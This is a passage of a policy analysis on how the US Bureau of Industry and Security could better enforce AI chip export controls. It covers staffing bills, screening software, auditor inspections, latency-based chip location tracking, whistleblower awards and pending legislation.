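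To address the shortage of engineers, Representatives Jefferson Shreve and Kamlager-Dove introduced the BIS STRENGTH Act in January 2026. It would let BIS hire up to 25 outside experts for up to five years at higher pay, according to Congress.wiki's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026). They could earn as much as the vice president, whose salary was officially about $290,000 in 2025. The top salary in BIS's recent advertisements for engineers was $197,200. Paying all 25 experts the maximum would cost only about $2.3 million a year more than paying them $197,200 each, or 1 percent of BIS's 2026 budget.

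The bill's summary also raised the concern that career staff would resent better-paid newcomers, which could matter in an agency that has already lost many veterans. BIS could reduce the problem by asking the newcomers to train permanent staff, which would also keep some of the newcomers' knowledge at the agency after their five years. Higher pay would not remove the conflict-of-interest rules that are a problem for engineers who own shares in chip companies.

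BIS could also make more use of the direct hiring authority that let it keep its temporary staff after 2022. Direct hiring doesn't shorten the wait for a security clearance, so BIS would still have to start recruiting well before it needs someone.

BIS should judge these reforms by how many technologies it has at least two qualified people for and how many of the new experts are still there after three years, rather than by the number of hires, which is a poor measure.

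### Data systems and AI

Others think the staff mainly need better tools. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in 2024 that BIS needs better technology more than anything else, because its agents work with "Google searches and giant spreadsheets". CSIS had recommended modern data science and machine learning two years earlier, according to ExecutiveGov's *CSIS*. Dorsey reported that BIS relies on systems from 2006 and 2008. In 2026, the inspector general found that specialists still searched shipping records by hand, which suggests that little had changed.

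Language models could automate much of the paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposed an online platform where companies would upload licenses, invoices and shipping documents for automatic review. Software could find missing serial numbers and inconsistencies between documents, while licensing officers would still judge the buyer.

Screening software would help to choose inspections, but it would also create work. Suppose 1,000 of the roughly 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in a year are illegal, and a program catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. (Apart from the number of exports, these figures are made up.) The results would be:

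| | Exports | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 1,000 | 900 |
| Legal | 1,789,000 | 17,890 |
| Total | 1,790,000 | 18,790 |

Only about one in 21 exports flagged by the program would be illegal, compared with one in 1,790 exports overall. BIS selected 174 of all these exports for a check in fiscal 2024. If it checked 174 flagged exports at random, it could expect to find about eight violations, while checking 174 chosen at random from all exports would usually find none. The real gain would be smaller because BIS's specialists already do better than random selection. BIS would also have more than 100 flagged exports for every check it made, so it would still need people to rank them and follow up.

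BIS can test such a program on closed cases before relying on it. The test should include known smuggling schemes and ordinary sales, and compare the program's mistakes with those of experienced staff. New software will not help much if the Defense Department's reviewers still can't open BIS's files, or if applications are waiting for Kessler.

### Checks by exporters and auditors

Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even a $450 million budget would close the gap in enforcement. They describe ten ways to verify where chips are, who has them and what they are used for, and think all ten could be in place within about a year. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry them out, although BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors. The table gives their ratings for five of the methods. The last column is inferred from the steps each method involves.

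| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness | Work left for BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | High | Expensive, and owners can stage equipment | Accredit auditors and repeat some visits |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video | Visit doubtful sites |
| Location check by response time | High | Little coverage during shipping and storage | Set standards and investigate alarms |
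| Customer checks before export | Medium | No monitoring after the sale | Audit the companies' checks |
| Export document checks | Low | Forged papers | Share records and investigate mismatches |

The Super Micro case shows why inspectors need training. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a site with dummy servers carrying manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that the company being inspected submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance. They also recommend that inspectors check those credentials on arrival, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works.

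Private checks also create a conflict of interest, because an exporter earns money from the sale and may prefer an auditor who asks few questions. When chips are resold, Nvidia and the server makers generally aren't liable for what the reseller does unless they knew about the diversion, though BIS's guidance warns them not to avoid finding out. Many resellers are small firms outside the United States, where auditors may have trouble getting records.

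BIS could keep auditors honest by repeating some of their inspections without warning. An officer can do about 120 checks a year, so if auditors visited 1,000 sites a year and BIS repeated 5 percent of the visits, the repeats would take less than half of one officer's time. Investigating failures would take more staff time. If 5 percent of the 1,000 sites failed, BIS would open 50 investigations a year. Cases last about four and a half years, so around 225 would eventually be open at once. At the current average of 26 cases per agent, they would fully occupy nearly nine agents.

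The repeat visits would also show whether auditing works. If BIS found chips missing at sites that auditors had approved, it should withdraw the auditors' accreditation or end the program. The November rule made part of this harder by abolishing the special authorization for trusted data centers, which had required them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald had cited those duties as a model for wider recordkeeping.

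### Location tracking

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers from it. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

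A smuggler can delay a chip's response, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign its response with a secret key so that another computer can't respond in its place. This method can't locate an unplugged chip, so staff would still have to ask why it stopped responding.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Townhall reported. That objection has been weaker since November 30, when Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for government audits. BIS would still need its own engineers to test the software, because Nvidia has an interest in its customers passing those audits.

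In a good trial, BIS would move some test chips without telling the company and count how many the tracking system detected. BIS should also measure how many of the alarms it investigates and how long that takes, since tracking achieves little if nobody follows up.

### Whistleblower awards

Insiders may know that a customer is false long before an inspector could find out. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people whose original information leads to a successful case 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The article is by a law firm that could gain clients from the bill. In a case the size of Applied Materials, the award would be about $25 million to $76 million. In July 2025, Senate appropriators voted to urge BIS to create a reward program, according to Export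 Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

The awards would work best against established companies, because a whistleblower would receive nothing if the penalty went uncollected. An employee of a shell company with no assets would have little financial reason to come forward, unless the tip also exposed a richer supplier. The program would also add to the leads of agents who already have an average of 19 each, and BIS would need staff to sort the tips and protect the sources. The program's success would be better measured by how many major cases began with an insider and how much sooner investigators got their evidence than by the number of tips.

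### Bills before Congress

The chip bills gained support after the scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed. On December 1, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang admitted under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last leader to approve adding three of the bills to the final defense bill, Eastland reported.

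For the other bills, the latest steps come from Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), LegiScan's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) and Bennet (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, as well as the summaries already mentioned:

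| Bill | Main effect on BIS | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of the most advanced chips to China | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires tracking or inventory monitoring | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
| Match Act | Extends controls on chipmaking tools after talks with allies | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
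| Remote Access Security Act | Allows licensing of remote access to chips | Passed the House |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Creates whistleblower awards | Passed the Senate in May 2026 |
| BIS Licensing Efficiency Act | Sets a deadline and requires reports and an audit | House committee approved it 44–0 in April 2026 |
| BIS License Administration Enhancement Act | Creates advisory committees and limits private letters | House committee approved it 43–1; senators introduced a version in June 2026 |
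| BIS STRENGTH Act | Allows higher pay for 25 experts | Introduced in January 2026 |

Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century. Bills that do not become law before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

All three bills in the defense package would give BIS new work. It would have to write a tracking standard, license the servicing of machines and help negotiate with allies, although its office for working with allies was empty in April. The defense bill authorizes programs but does not fund them. Negotiators are discussing another stopgap funding bill into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, so BIS could take on these duties months before it gets any money to hire people for them.
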